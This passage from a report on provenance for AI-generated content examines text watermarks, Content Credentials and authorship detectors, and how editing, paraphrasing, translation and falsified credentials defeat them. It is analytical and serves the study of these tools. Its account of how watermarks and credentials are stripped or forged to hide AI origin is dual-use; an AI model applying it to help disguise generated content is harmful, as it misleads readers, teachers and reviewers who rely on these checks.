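Unmarked text reaches a *z* of 2.5 about once in 160 texts and a *z* of 4 about once in 32,000. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays would flag about 62 of them at a threshold of 2.5 and probably none at a threshold of 4. However, the higher threshold requires longer texts. Pure AI text reaches an average *z* of 4 at 64 tokens, while text that is one-quarter AI needs about 1,024. Because 4 is the average, roughly half of such texts would still score below the threshold.

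A longer text makes a watermark easier to detect only if the AI's share of the text stays the same. If someone pastes one AI paragraph into a long report of their own, every page they add weakens the signal, even when the paragraph itself is unchanged.

### What copying and editing do

Claude's watermark survives copying and pasting into an email or a code editor because it adds no hidden characters and so doesn't depend on the file format. An excerpt also keeps the watermark, except in its first few tokens, whose scores depended on words that are no longer there. But excerpts are short, which makes the watermark harder to detect.

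Editing removes the watermark signal from more tokens than the editor changes. Diaa and colleagues point out that changing one token also changes the calculation for the tokens after it. Suppose each score depends on the three preceding tokens, and an editor replaces 100 of 400 AI tokens. A position keeps its signal only if it and the three before it are untouched. If the replacements are scattered at random, about 32% of positions (0.75⁴) meet that condition, and *z* in the green-list example drops from 10 to about 3.2. If the editor instead replaces one block of 100 tokens, 297 positions keep their signal and *z* is about 7.4. Real editing is usually somewhere in between, since people reword some sentences and leave others alone.

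OpenAI's figures for its own watermark show a similarly steep drop. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when OpenAI sets it to flag 1% of unmarked ones. That rate falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

Editing makes a positive result less reliable. Suppose a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 short student answers. If the students leave the AI text alone, the detector flags about 80 AI answers and nine human ones, a precision of 90%. If they change a quarter of the words, it flags about 17 AI answers and the same nine human ones. Precision falls to 65%, and the detector misses about 83 AI answers.

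Some published results look much better than this. *ByteMark* (2026) tested marked texts after deleting 15% of their words at random, or inserting random tokens amounting to 15% of their length. For both SynthID-Text and the green list, the AUC stayed above 0.95, which means that a marked text still outscored a human one more than 95% of the time. But a detector has to compare each score with a fixed threshold, and *ByteMark* warns that a high AUC after editing doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold set on unedited text. For example, if editing halved the score of every marked text, those texts could still rank above nearly all human writing even though most of them fell below the threshold.

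Thorough rewording usually removes the watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a detector found SynthID-Text's watermark in 59 texts, but could no longer find it in 58 of them after paraphrasing. That experiment used an open-source test version that detected only 20% of marked texts before paraphrasing, so the result is weak evidence of how well Google's or Anthropic's deployed systems withstand it. The same paper cites separate tests from 2025 in which detection of SynthID-Text fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

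Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a rewrite that replaces every word to remove it. It adds that whether the rewritten text is still AI-generated is arguable. That is fair about the wording, but the argument and its order may still be Claude's, and a watermark is not evidence of either.

### Finding the marked passage

A score for a whole document can't show which paragraph the AI wrote. Several groups have worked on locating the AI text since 2025, and their results depend heavily on whether that text is in one continuous block.

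Sander and colleagues hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document, at a 1% error rate, stopped detecting them once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Their own method scores overlapping windows of different lengths and picks out the strongest. Checking many windows raises the chance of a false match, so each window needs stronger evidence, but the evidence required grows slowly as the document gets longer. The method still easily found the passage in a 12,000-token document in which only 3.3% of the tokens were watermarked.

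They then cut the 400 tokens into equal pieces and spread them through a document of 8,000 tokens. The method still worked with three pieces but worked less well with five, when each was about 80 tokens long. Eighty tokens is a short paragraph, and many people use AI for passages shorter than that.

Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, also look for marked stretches. Their method, WISER, can find several in one text, and its running time grows in proportion to the text's length, so it is practical for long documents. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) addresses the easier problem of estimating how much of a text is marked, without locating the marked parts.

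The hardest task is to decide whether each token is watermarked after somebody has edited the whole text. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, prove that finding marked positions is harder than detecting that a text contains some. They also prove that no method in the broad class they study can reliably sort every position into marked and unmarked. Any such method that selects enough positions to include the weakly marked ones also selects too many unmarked ones.

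In their experiments, the researchers had a small open model continue 1,000 news-like texts by 400 tokens each, then replaced 10% to 40% of the tokens at random. The table shows the share of surviving marked positions that each method found while wrongly selecting up to 5% of the other positions. Temperature controls how varied a model's word choices are.

| Method | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 |
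|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues' method | 43% | 20% | 12% |
| WISER | 20% | 12% | 9% |

If 120 of a text's 400 positions still have their signal, the better method at temperature 1 would correctly select about 52 of them, miss the other 68 and wrongly select about 14 positions without the signal. That is accurate enough to direct a reviewer to a suspicious passage, but not to decide who wrote a particular sentence.

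Even a perfect result would not show who wrote each word. Blanchet and colleagues count a position as marked only if the token and the three before it are unchanged. When a person changes one word, the next three can therefore count as unmarked even though the AI wrote them, so an unmarked word may be either the person's or the AI's.

### Detecting that somebody edited the text later

A different kind of watermark can reveal edits directly. In *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025) divide the vocabulary into groups and push the model to choose from them in a fixed order. With two groups, A and B, the tokens should run A, B, A, B. If a person inserts a word, the text may contain two A's in a row, and the break in the pattern shows roughly where the edit is.

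A two-group pattern has trouble detecting deletions of two, four or six tokens because the remaining tokens still alternate. For example, deleting two neighbouring tokens from A, B, A, B leaves A, B. A longer pattern with four groups (A, C, A, D, B, C, B, D) detects many of these deletions.

The researchers tested edits of one to six tokens in texts of 64 tokens. They counted an edit as found if the method flagged a position within three tokens of it, and they allowed false alarms at 10% of unedited positions. Accuracy rose quickly with the length of the edit, but edits of one or two tokens remained hard to find. This is a serious gap because adding one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

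The pattern also has to be strong. At the main setting in the experiments, the weight the model gives to a token in the expected group rises about 330-fold, and stronger settings made the text measurably less natural. SynthID-Text is designed to avoid this loss of naturalness, which is a good reason for vendors to prefer it even though it can't show edits this way.

### Why code carries little watermark

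A watermark needs places where the model could reasonably have written something else. The usual measure of this freedom is entropy, which *SSG* (2026) defines as *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next token and the sum covers all of them. If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits, and the watermark's key can have almost no influence on which word the model picks.

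Much of a program is predictable. Every opening bracket needs a closing one, and a variable needs the same name each time it appears. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) calls the next token in code "near-deterministic", and *SSG* lists database queries and structured data formats among the other cases that are difficult to watermark.

If only 55% of the tokens in AI-written code are favoured, instead of the 75% assumed for prose, the green-list formula requires 1,600 tokens of pure AI code to reach a *z* of 4, compared with 64 tokens of prose. The address-checking function from the start of this report would probably be far too short to reach that score. The command that deleted 300 real orders could not reach it, since it was a single line with few choices of token.

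Anthropic says that code generally has less of the watermark than other text, and that the watermark can use arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. When developers tidy up code, comments are the part they are most likely to rewrite or delete. So for most software, a commit trailer or an edit log will be better evidence than a watermark, despite the faults in trailers and logs described earlier.

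It is unclear whether watermarking harms the code a model writes. When Sander and colleagues turned their watermark on, a model's scores on two programming benchmarks fell by one or two points on average, which was within the normal variation between runs. Some answers failed because the model had left out an import line.

### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini do now

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with an EU rule that took effect on 2 August 2026. It marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched since that date have the watermark from the start, and Anthropic has added it to some older ones, such as Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The watermark covers Claude's apps, Claude Code, the API (which connects other companies' software to Claude), and access through Amazon,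 Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably if a developer changes its sampling settings.

Few people can check a text for the watermark. The detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, and for businesses that must check their own Claude output under the EU rules. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people still couldn't test a text in late November. Restricting access has a reasonable purpose, since anyone who could query the detector freely could keep editing a text until the watermark was no longer detected. But a student accused on the basis of a watermark can't rerun the test. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* adds that Anthropic has published no exact detection percentages, so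 outsiders can't calculate precision for Claude's detector as they can from OpenAI's figures.

A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved. The watermark doesn't identify the user or the conversation, and Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". A negative result isn't evidence of human authorship, because the text may be too short, heavily edited or from another company's model.

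Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams who use Claude "to simply clean up, translate, or format" press releases could leave an AI signature in them. Whether Claude's edits mark a person's own writing depends on which of the three tasks it does.

Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations are fully marked, because Claude chooses every word. If a press officer writes a release in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English, a detector should find the mark in the translation, even though all the ideas are hers.

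Proofreading leaves much less signal, even if Claude sends back the whole release, because Claude copies nearly all of it and copying involves no choice of words for the key to influence. Suppose the release is 800 tokens and Claude corrects 30 of them. Even if those corrections carried as much signal as free prose, the green-list *z* would be only about 0.5. Anthropic accordingly says that corrections to grammar and punctuation may be too few to register. Formatting should leave even less signal. The effect of a request to "clean up" the release is uncertain, because it can mean anything from fixing commas to rewriting half the sentences. If Claude rewrote 400 of the 800 tokens, *z* would be about 7, the same as if the press officer had pasted in 400 tokens of new material from Claude.

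OpenAI's watermarking system, textGrain, has a narrower scope. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it applies to eligible output in the EU and that API customers anywhere can opt in. A student in Texas therefore gets unmarked text from the ChatGPT app but marked text from Claude. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) says that textGrain covers code as well as prose. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations" and gives researchers the first access to detection.

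Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, as Every notes, but at first the watermark did not cover the API. ETH SRI's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* found no reliable sign of it in text from the Gemini 1.5 API, which matched Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website used it. Those tests are too old to show whether Google's API watermarks text under the new EU rules.

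Each company has its own key, so a teacher who wanted to check for all three watermarks would need access to three detectors. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, about 3% of honest students would be flagged by at least one. None would detect text from an unmarked model that a student runs on a home computer.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) conclude in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much of a platform's text is AI-written than to judging single documents. They compare this to testing wastewater for a disease. With OpenAI's figures, a platform whose detector flagged 89 of 1,000 unedited passages could subtract the expected false alarms, allow for the missed AI texts, and correctly estimate that AI wrote 10% of the passages, without having to accuse any individual author.

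But editing distorts this estimate too. If people had changed a quarter of the words in the AI passages, the detector would flag only about 26 of the 1,000, and the same calculation would put the AI share at 2%. A platform that doesn't know how heavily people edit can't tell whether AI use has fallen or people are editing more.

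## How do records of origin get lost or falsified?

Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark even when nobody is trying to hide anything, and many other records of origin are at least as easy to lose. Provenance laundering means passing work through steps that leave its record of origin missing or false, by accident or on purpose. Many of the cases described so far were accidents, though the term sounds like an accusation.

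Records of origin often disappear in ordinary handling. A squash merge can drop a commit's trailer, and pasting a chatbot's answer into a code editor does not carry over the conversation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding (saving a picture again in compressed form) and most uploads strip the signed metadata known as Content Credentials from pictures.

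People also conceal AI use deliberately. A student might retype a chatbot's essay, or a developer might turn off an AI trailer so that an employer won't see it. The finished work usually looks the same as it would if the record had been lost by accident, so a missing record is poor evidence of dishonesty. An investigator would need other evidence, such as a message in which the student mentions the retyping.

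A record can also be wrong. In the MIP* = RE project, Git credited researchers with commits that agents had made, and VS Code credited Copilot with commits that people had written. Those were accidents too, although people sometimes falsify records on purpose. A false record often does more damage than a missing one, because a reader who finds a convincing record has little reason to look for other evidence.

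### How a Content Credential works

The Content Credentials standard is meant to make records of origin hard to falsify. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Version 2.3 of the group's technical specification describes the format (C2PA, 2026).

Suppose a newspaper's designer generates a picture of a flooded street with an AI image program. The program attaches a credential in five steps:

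1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when and how the program made it.
2. One assertion must state whether the program created the picture or opened an existing one. For a newly created picture, C2PA's implementation guidance says the program must also fill in a field called "digitalSourceType". If a generative model made the picture, the value is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".
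3. It calculates a hash from the file's contents and adds that as another assertion.
4. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate identifies the signer.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential, and usually embeds the manifest in the file.

The designer then crops the picture in a photo editor. The editor adds a second manifest, which lists the crop and names the AI picture as the "parent" of the new one. If she combines several pictures, the manifest can list each as a "component". Anyone who checks the cropped version can follow the chain back to the manifest with the AI field. A later program may delete some assertions from an earlier manifest, for example to protect someone's privacy, but it must record the deletion and may not delete the list of actions.

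This chain identifies programs better than it identifies people. In January 2024 C2PA removed the fields for naming people from its standard and introduced a default list of trusted signers, which covers hardware and software. The newspaper's credential would therefore be evidence that an AI program made the picture and a photo-editing program cropped it, but it wouldn't normally show that the designer used them.

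### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature is strong evidence that whoever held the key signed those statements and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since, but it isn't evidence that the statements are true or complete. C2PA's guiding principles limit the standard to checking that the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and haven't been tampered with.

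*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image. The signature was genuine, but a reader would have wrongly concluded that the camera had taken the picture. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons.

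Golaszewski and colleagues also found that some changes to a signed file can go undetected. The C2PA standard lets a program leave parts of a file outside the hash so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location outside the hash, and the researchers changed it without the checking tool detecting the edit. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until its designers fix such problems. However, they did not break the cryptography itself, and none of their four illustrated examples changed the AI field in a signed file.

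A credential can also stop working even if nobody changes the file. An unaltered image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although according to the specification a photograph's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

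### When both checks pass and disagree

An AI-generated image can have a watermark as well as a credential. The watermark is an invisible pattern in the pixels, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the watermark and the credential contradict each other.

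They generated 500 pictures with an open image model and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. They signed one set of copies with a credential that disclosed the AI model, and another set with a credential that listed only an edit by "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the AI field. When they submitted the same picture to a public checking site with each credential in turn, the site reported the first version as AI-generated and displayed the second as human-edited. The watermark was detectable in both. Nemecek and colleagues call this contradiction the "Integrity Clash". It arises because the site checks only the credential, the watermark detector checks only the pixels, and each check passes. (They use "provenance laundering" more narrowly than it is used here, for passing watermarked AI content through a legitimate signing process without disclosing its origin.)

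The site warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A certificate from a recognised issuer would not have triggered the warning.

The misleading credential listed an edit and left out the AI, so the paper overstates when it says the credential asserted human authorship. C2PA's guidance also suggests that a program that creates a picture must disclose AI generation, although the paper states that C2PA doesn't require signers to do so. The credential apparently broke the current rules, because it lacked the required statement that the program had created or opened the picture, yet the site still displayed it. Stricter enforcement would not close the gap, because a photo editor that follows every rule can truthfully record that it opened an existing picture. If that picture was AI-generated and arrived without a credential,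 no record in the chain will show that AI was involved.

Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint check that tests for a valid credential, an AI disclosure within that credential, and a watermark, and compares the results. The table gives their name for each outcome and the number of images they tested.

| Valid credential? | AI watermark found? | Outcome | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | 500 |
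| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | 500 |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content | 0 |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | Verified synthetic | 500 |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | Authenticated fake | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 3,500 |

The check classified all 3,500 correctly. Of the 2,000 authenticated fakes, 1,500 were pictures that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

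The perfect score depends on a very strong watermark. The detector counted a watermark as present if it recovered at least 75% of the 256 bits. It recovered at least 90% of the bits from every marked picture, even after the alterations, and about 50% from unmarked ones, as chance would produce. With inputs that clear, the joint check only had to apply its own rules. This is good evidence that software can easily find these contradictions when the watermark is intact, but it doesn't show how the check would perform with a weaker one.

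The experiment also didn't test the risk to honest photographers, because all 500 original pictures were AI-generated and none was a human's photograph with a valid credential. Such a photograph belongs in the same "authenticated content" row as an AI picture that has lost its watermark and has a misleading credential. Nemecek and colleagues consider the AI picture's misclassification arguably more dangerous than the Integrity Clash, because the joint check can't detect it.

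### AI-made parts in other files

Microsoft's review of the available methods, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that no foolproof method exists, even though Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success.

One gap it identifies is especially relevant to mixed work. If someone pastes AI-made pixels into another file, that file's credential may not mention them. For example, the newspaper's designer might paste an AI-generated boat into a real photograph of a flood. The credential would correctly lead back to a camera, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the boat. Young and colleagues say that the gap narrows when a service generates and signs the picture online, or when the editing program accounts for the full history. Under C2PA, the program can list the boat as a component, but only if it has information about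 where the boat came from. An ordinary paste probably won't supply that information, just as Git AI can't detect that a pasted function came from a chatbot.

The opposite error makes a real photograph look fake. If someone uses AI to make a trivial change to a genuine picture, its credential will accurately report AI use, but a website that shows only the label "AI" will mislead readers. Young and colleagues call doing this deliberately a "reversal" attack. They recommend showing which part of the picture changed, with a small copy of the original, so readers can judge whether the edit matters.

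Websites also differ in whether they display a credential. In the review's examples, LinkedIn displayed one automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label after the person uploading the picture chose to add it.

Claude's files can cause a similar misunderstanding without any attacker. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to supported files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images, and anyone can check them with a free tool. A credential means Claude processed the file. If the designer draws a chart herself and has Claude convert it to another format, the result can have a Claude credential even though the data and design are hers.

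The reliability of a record also depends on where it is signed. A cloud service controls both the program that writes the assertions and the key that signs them. On a personal computer, the owner can usually alter any program, including the one that writes the assertions. Young and colleagues therefore expect credentials signed on personal devices to include more inaccurate statements. C2PA has begun to give certificates different security levels, but this will help only if readers see the level and understand it.

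### Credentials in plain text

Before version 2.3, C2PA could attach credentials to Word documents and PDFs, which have room for metadata. C2PA announced that version 2.3, from December 2025, added support for plain text. Young and colleagues' review, published only a month later, still described support as limited to structured documents.

Plain text has no separate place for metadata, so the credential has to be part of the text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them at the end. Copying the whole text also copies these characters, so the credential can survive when someone pastes the text into an email.

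The credential breaks much more easily when people edit the text. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another software library for this method, the credential contains a hash of the visible text, so changing one word should break the match. The table compares this method with a statistical text watermark, based on how each one works.

| What someone does | Credential in invisible characters | Text watermark |
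|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole text unchanged | Present and still matches | Unchanged |
| Copies it all and changes one word | Present but no longer matches | Almost unchanged |
| Copies it all into a longer document | Present but no longer matches | Harder to detect |
| Copies a paragraph from the middle | Left behind | Present, but harder to detect in a short passage |
| Retypes it | Lost | Unchanged |

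If a person pastes signed text from two chatbots into one document, the document contains two credentials, which Encypher's library reports as an error.

The copying also works only if every program along the way keeps the invisible characters. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard for text characters, Constable and Hadley (2026) conclude that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the standard doesn't allow. They accept that the design is unlikely to disrupt text search or display. But programs have little reason to preserve characters used against the rules. *c2pa_unstructured_text* reports that C2PA itself wants this method used only where no other is feasible.

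C2PA has a different method for source code. *c2pa-structured-text*, the documentation of a library for this method, gives examples with the credential in a visible block inside a comment. The hash covers the file exactly as stored, so even an automatic formatter that changes only the spacing should break the match. If the developer from the address example downloads a signed file from a chatbot and copies one function into her own project, she will probably leave the comment block behind. If she copies the block too, its hash won't match her file.

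### Do layered signals make up for each other's weaknesses?

Many supporters of credentials and watermarks accept that each can fail and recommend using both. This is good advice for guarding against accidental loss. Suppose uploading destroys the credential on 90 of 100 AI pictures and the watermark on five. If the two kinds of loss are unrelated, only about four or five pictures will lose both.

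A watermark can also help recover a lost credential. In the design that Young and colleagues favour, the watermark contains an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the credential. They examined 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (stored hashes that can match similar pictures), and rated 20 as high-confidence. The attached credential is valid in 16 of these, and in the other four the watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file.

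That last condition is hard to meet because re-encoding changes a file's bytes, so the hash no longer matches even if the picture looks identical. Young and colleagues rate such a result as low-confidence and suggest that tools for the public leave it out. A reader on a social media site that re-encodes its pictures would therefore often see nothing, even though the watermark had led to the right record. C2PA's guidance is more permissive and describes a news reader who looks up the stored credential and compares the two pictures by eye. That seems reasonable for a journalist with time to investigate, but riskier for someone scrolling through hundreds of posts.

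Layering helps less against false records unless the software compares the signals. In Young and colleagues' procedure, the check stops once the attached credential proves valid, so it misses any watermark that contradicts the credential. This is defensible in the case they analysed, where Microsoft generated and signed the picture and could vouch for the credential's statements. But if a website applied this procedure to every trusted signer, it would rate a picture like Nemecek and colleagues' authenticated fakes as high-confidence once the picture had a recognised certificate. Detecting such a fake requires the joint check, which reads the watermark even when the credential is valid.

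Deliberate concealment is harder to counter. Someone who wants to hide AI use has a reason to defeat every signal, so the losses are no longer independent. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat all three methods. Many AI pictures may also have had only one signal to begin with, or none. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% supported C2PA-style labels, though these figures predate the EU's marking rules and are probably higher now. People can also run open models that add no marks, and for work from those models, neither a joint check nor a search for a stored credential will find anything.

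## Can authorship be worked out afterwards?

Readers often receive finished work without an edit log, commit label or watermark they can check. They can instead run detection software on it, look for signs of AI use themselves, or ask the author.

### Finding agents' commits after hiding the labels

Researchers can use optional commit labels to test detection software. They hide the labels on commits that an agent labeled, then check whether the software still identifies those commits. Horikawa, Li and colleagues did this in *Agent or Human?* (2026), using 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 open-source projects, including work by five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. They removed trailers, tool names and similar giveaways, trained several detectors on some of the projects, and tested them on the others.

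The best detector weighs the words in a commit's message and code. Its ROC AUC was 0.859, meaning it gave a random agent commit a higher score than a random human one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were by agents. Precision was this low because agents had made just 5.9% of the commits in the test. Precision depends on the hit rate *h* (the share of agent commits that the detector flags), the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of human commits that it flags) and the base rate *b* (the share of all commits that agents made):

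precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The detector flagged 49.7% of the agents' commits, and its published precision implies that it also flagged about 6.3% of people's commits. Out of 10,000 commits, agents would have made 590 and people 9,410. The detector would flag 293 of the agents' commits and about 590 of the people's, so agents would have made about 33% of the flagged commits. The table applies the same two rates to projects where agents made a larger or smaller share of the commits.

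| Share of commits by agents | Agent commits flagged, per 10,000 commits | Human commits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 20% | 994 | 502 | 66% |
| 50% | 2,485 | 314 | 89% |

A vendor that tested this detector on equal numbers of human and agent commits could therefore advertise 89% precision, but most of the detector's alarms would be false in a project with few agent commits.

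Some of the false alarms may be correct detections, because Horikawa and colleagues counted any commit without a recognised AI label as human, and agents often leave no label, as the MIP* = RE project showed. But the test was easier than detecting real concealment, because its agent commits came from people who had left the label on. Someone who removes a trailer to hide AI use may also rewrite the message.

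The scores are still useful for deciding what to review first. Of the 1% of commits that another of the researchers' detectors scored highest, 31.6% were by agents, about five times the share in a random sample. But that top 1% contained only 5.3% of all the agent commits, so a maintainer who stopped there would miss about 95% of them. A developer whose commit is in the top 1% also probably wrote it without an agent.

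### What gives an agent away

The detectors relied mostly on how agents describe their changes. In a typical project, the median commit message had 73 words when Claude Code wrote it and 10 when a person did. A detector that used only three counts, the words in the message, the lines changed and the files changed, had an AUC of 0.789. The researchers' main detector, which used 32 features, was barely better at 0.792.

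When each agent commit was compared with human commits of similar size from the same project, programming language and month, the main detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, which is close to guessing. The word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600, and to 0.533 when it had only the code. Copilot's commits remained somewhat easier to recognise.

A developer who writes thorough commit messages is therefore likely to be mistaken for an agent, and an agent told to keep its messages short is likely to pass as a person. The difference in length may also be shrinking, because people's messages have become longer since 2020.

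Detection was worse for agents that were missing from the training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the main detector's AUC for it was 0.702 and the word-based detector's was 0.524. At the cut-off score chosen for the other agents, the main detector caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. If a company's developers all switched to a new agent, the company's detection results could make it look as if AI use had almost stopped.

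Results also changed from month to month. A detector trained only on commits from June 2025, and not altered afterwards, had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. One possible cause is a change in Copilot's message template. The share of its messages containing the line "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April, then recovered. Detected AI use could therefore dip because a template changed, even if actual use stayed the same.

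### Prose that is part human and part AI

Prose detectors are now good at telling fully AI-written text from fully human text. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested two commercial ones, Pangram and GPTZero, on peer reviews, which are experts' assessments of papers submitted to a conference. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero 95.8%, while they wrongly flagged none and 1% of the human ones. (The detectors may have seen these old reviews in training, which would make the false-alarm figures look better than they should.)

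But the detectors sometimes mislabeled mixed text. Many conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their wording but not to supply the content. When a model had only polished a human review, Pangram labeled the review "AI" 3.1% of the time and GPTZero 3.4%, although both also have a "Mixed" label. The rate depended on the model used for polishing: Pangram's was 0.5% with GPT-5 and 5.5% with Qwen-3, a Chinese open model.

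NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of 3% could produce 2,250 wrongful accusations. There would be that many only if every reviewer had polished their review with AI. If a third of them had, there would be about 750 accusations against people who followed the rules, which is still far too many.

Trying to avoid suspicion can backfire. When the researchers put some polished reviews through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to look human, the share that GPTZero labeled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 65.6%.

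They also had models expand a human reviewer's main points into reviews about four times as long. Pangram labeled 92.6% of these "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed". Such reviews break a rule that allows AI only for polishing, but a human supplied the main criticisms. These labels are a good reason to doubt a widely reported claim by Pangram's makers that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference.

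Longer documents may allow firmer conclusions. Pangram checks a text in sections called windows. In 2026 NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers without review for substantial AI use, based partly on how many windows Pangram had flagged in each. If its errors in different windows were unrelated, a paper that AI had only polished would hardly ever have half its windows flagged. But one author's style runs through a whole paper, so the errors could well occur together. Most of Saha and colleagues' reviews fitted into one window, so they can't show whether this happens.

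Mixed text is hard to attribute partly because AI editing changes style in different ways from AI generation, not just to a lesser degree. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared 14 measures of style in about 5,000 human texts, 40,000 AI-generated texts and 273,420 human texts that an AI had edited. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts and used words more evenly. Editing increased variety only slightly and made word use less even. Its largest effect was to reduce the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words like "the" and "of".

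A simple classifier using those measures separated AI-edited text from AI-generated text with an AUC of 0.98, but from human text with an AUC of only 0.80. EditLens, a model built to measure AI editing and sold as Pangram 3.0, scored 0.85 on the first task and 0.97 on the second. Even 0.97 isn't good enough for accusing people. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of human texts, EditLens caught 91% of the edited ones. If AI had edited 100 of 1,000 student essays, EditLens would flag 91 of those and 45 of the 900 written without AI, so about a third of the flagged students would be innocent.

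### Measuring how much an AI edited

A single score for a whole text hides what kind of editing took place. An AI might lightly change 80 words of a 100-word paragraph, or completely replace 20 and leave the rest alone. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate these cases by multiplying two quantities:

overall editing = scope × intensity.

Scope is the share of words the AI changed, and intensity is the average size of the change to those words, from 0 to 1. If each light change has an intensity of 0.25, the first paragraph scores 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the second scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, even though the editing was very different.

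To train their detector, the researchers lined up human texts with AI-edited versions, so that it could learn which words had changed and by how much. In use, the detector has only the finished text. Its AUC for picking out edited words was 0.885. It also sorted whole texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with an F1 score of 0.916, falling to 0.865 on emails, a kind of writing absent from its training. (F1 combines precision and hit rate, and 1 is perfect.)

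The detector distinguished ordinary revision from AI editing. When people revised their own drafts, the average score stayed at 0.011, while AI-edited versions of the same drafts averaged 0.594. The detector was less dependable when a person had edited an AI's text, which is common. The score should fall after such edits, but in one dataset it did so in only 66% to 70% of cases, depending on how the researchers trained the detector. In another, where professional writers did the editing, it fell in 78% to 97% of cases.

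An editor could reasonably use the word-level scores to choose which passages to ask an author about, but Bao and colleagues warn against deciding misconduct cases on the scores alone.

### Who contributed the insight?

Suppose a peer reviewer notices that a paper never compares its method with the obvious alternative, and has a chatbot write up the criticism. The insight is still the reviewer's. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, tried to detect the source of the insight separately from the source of the wording.

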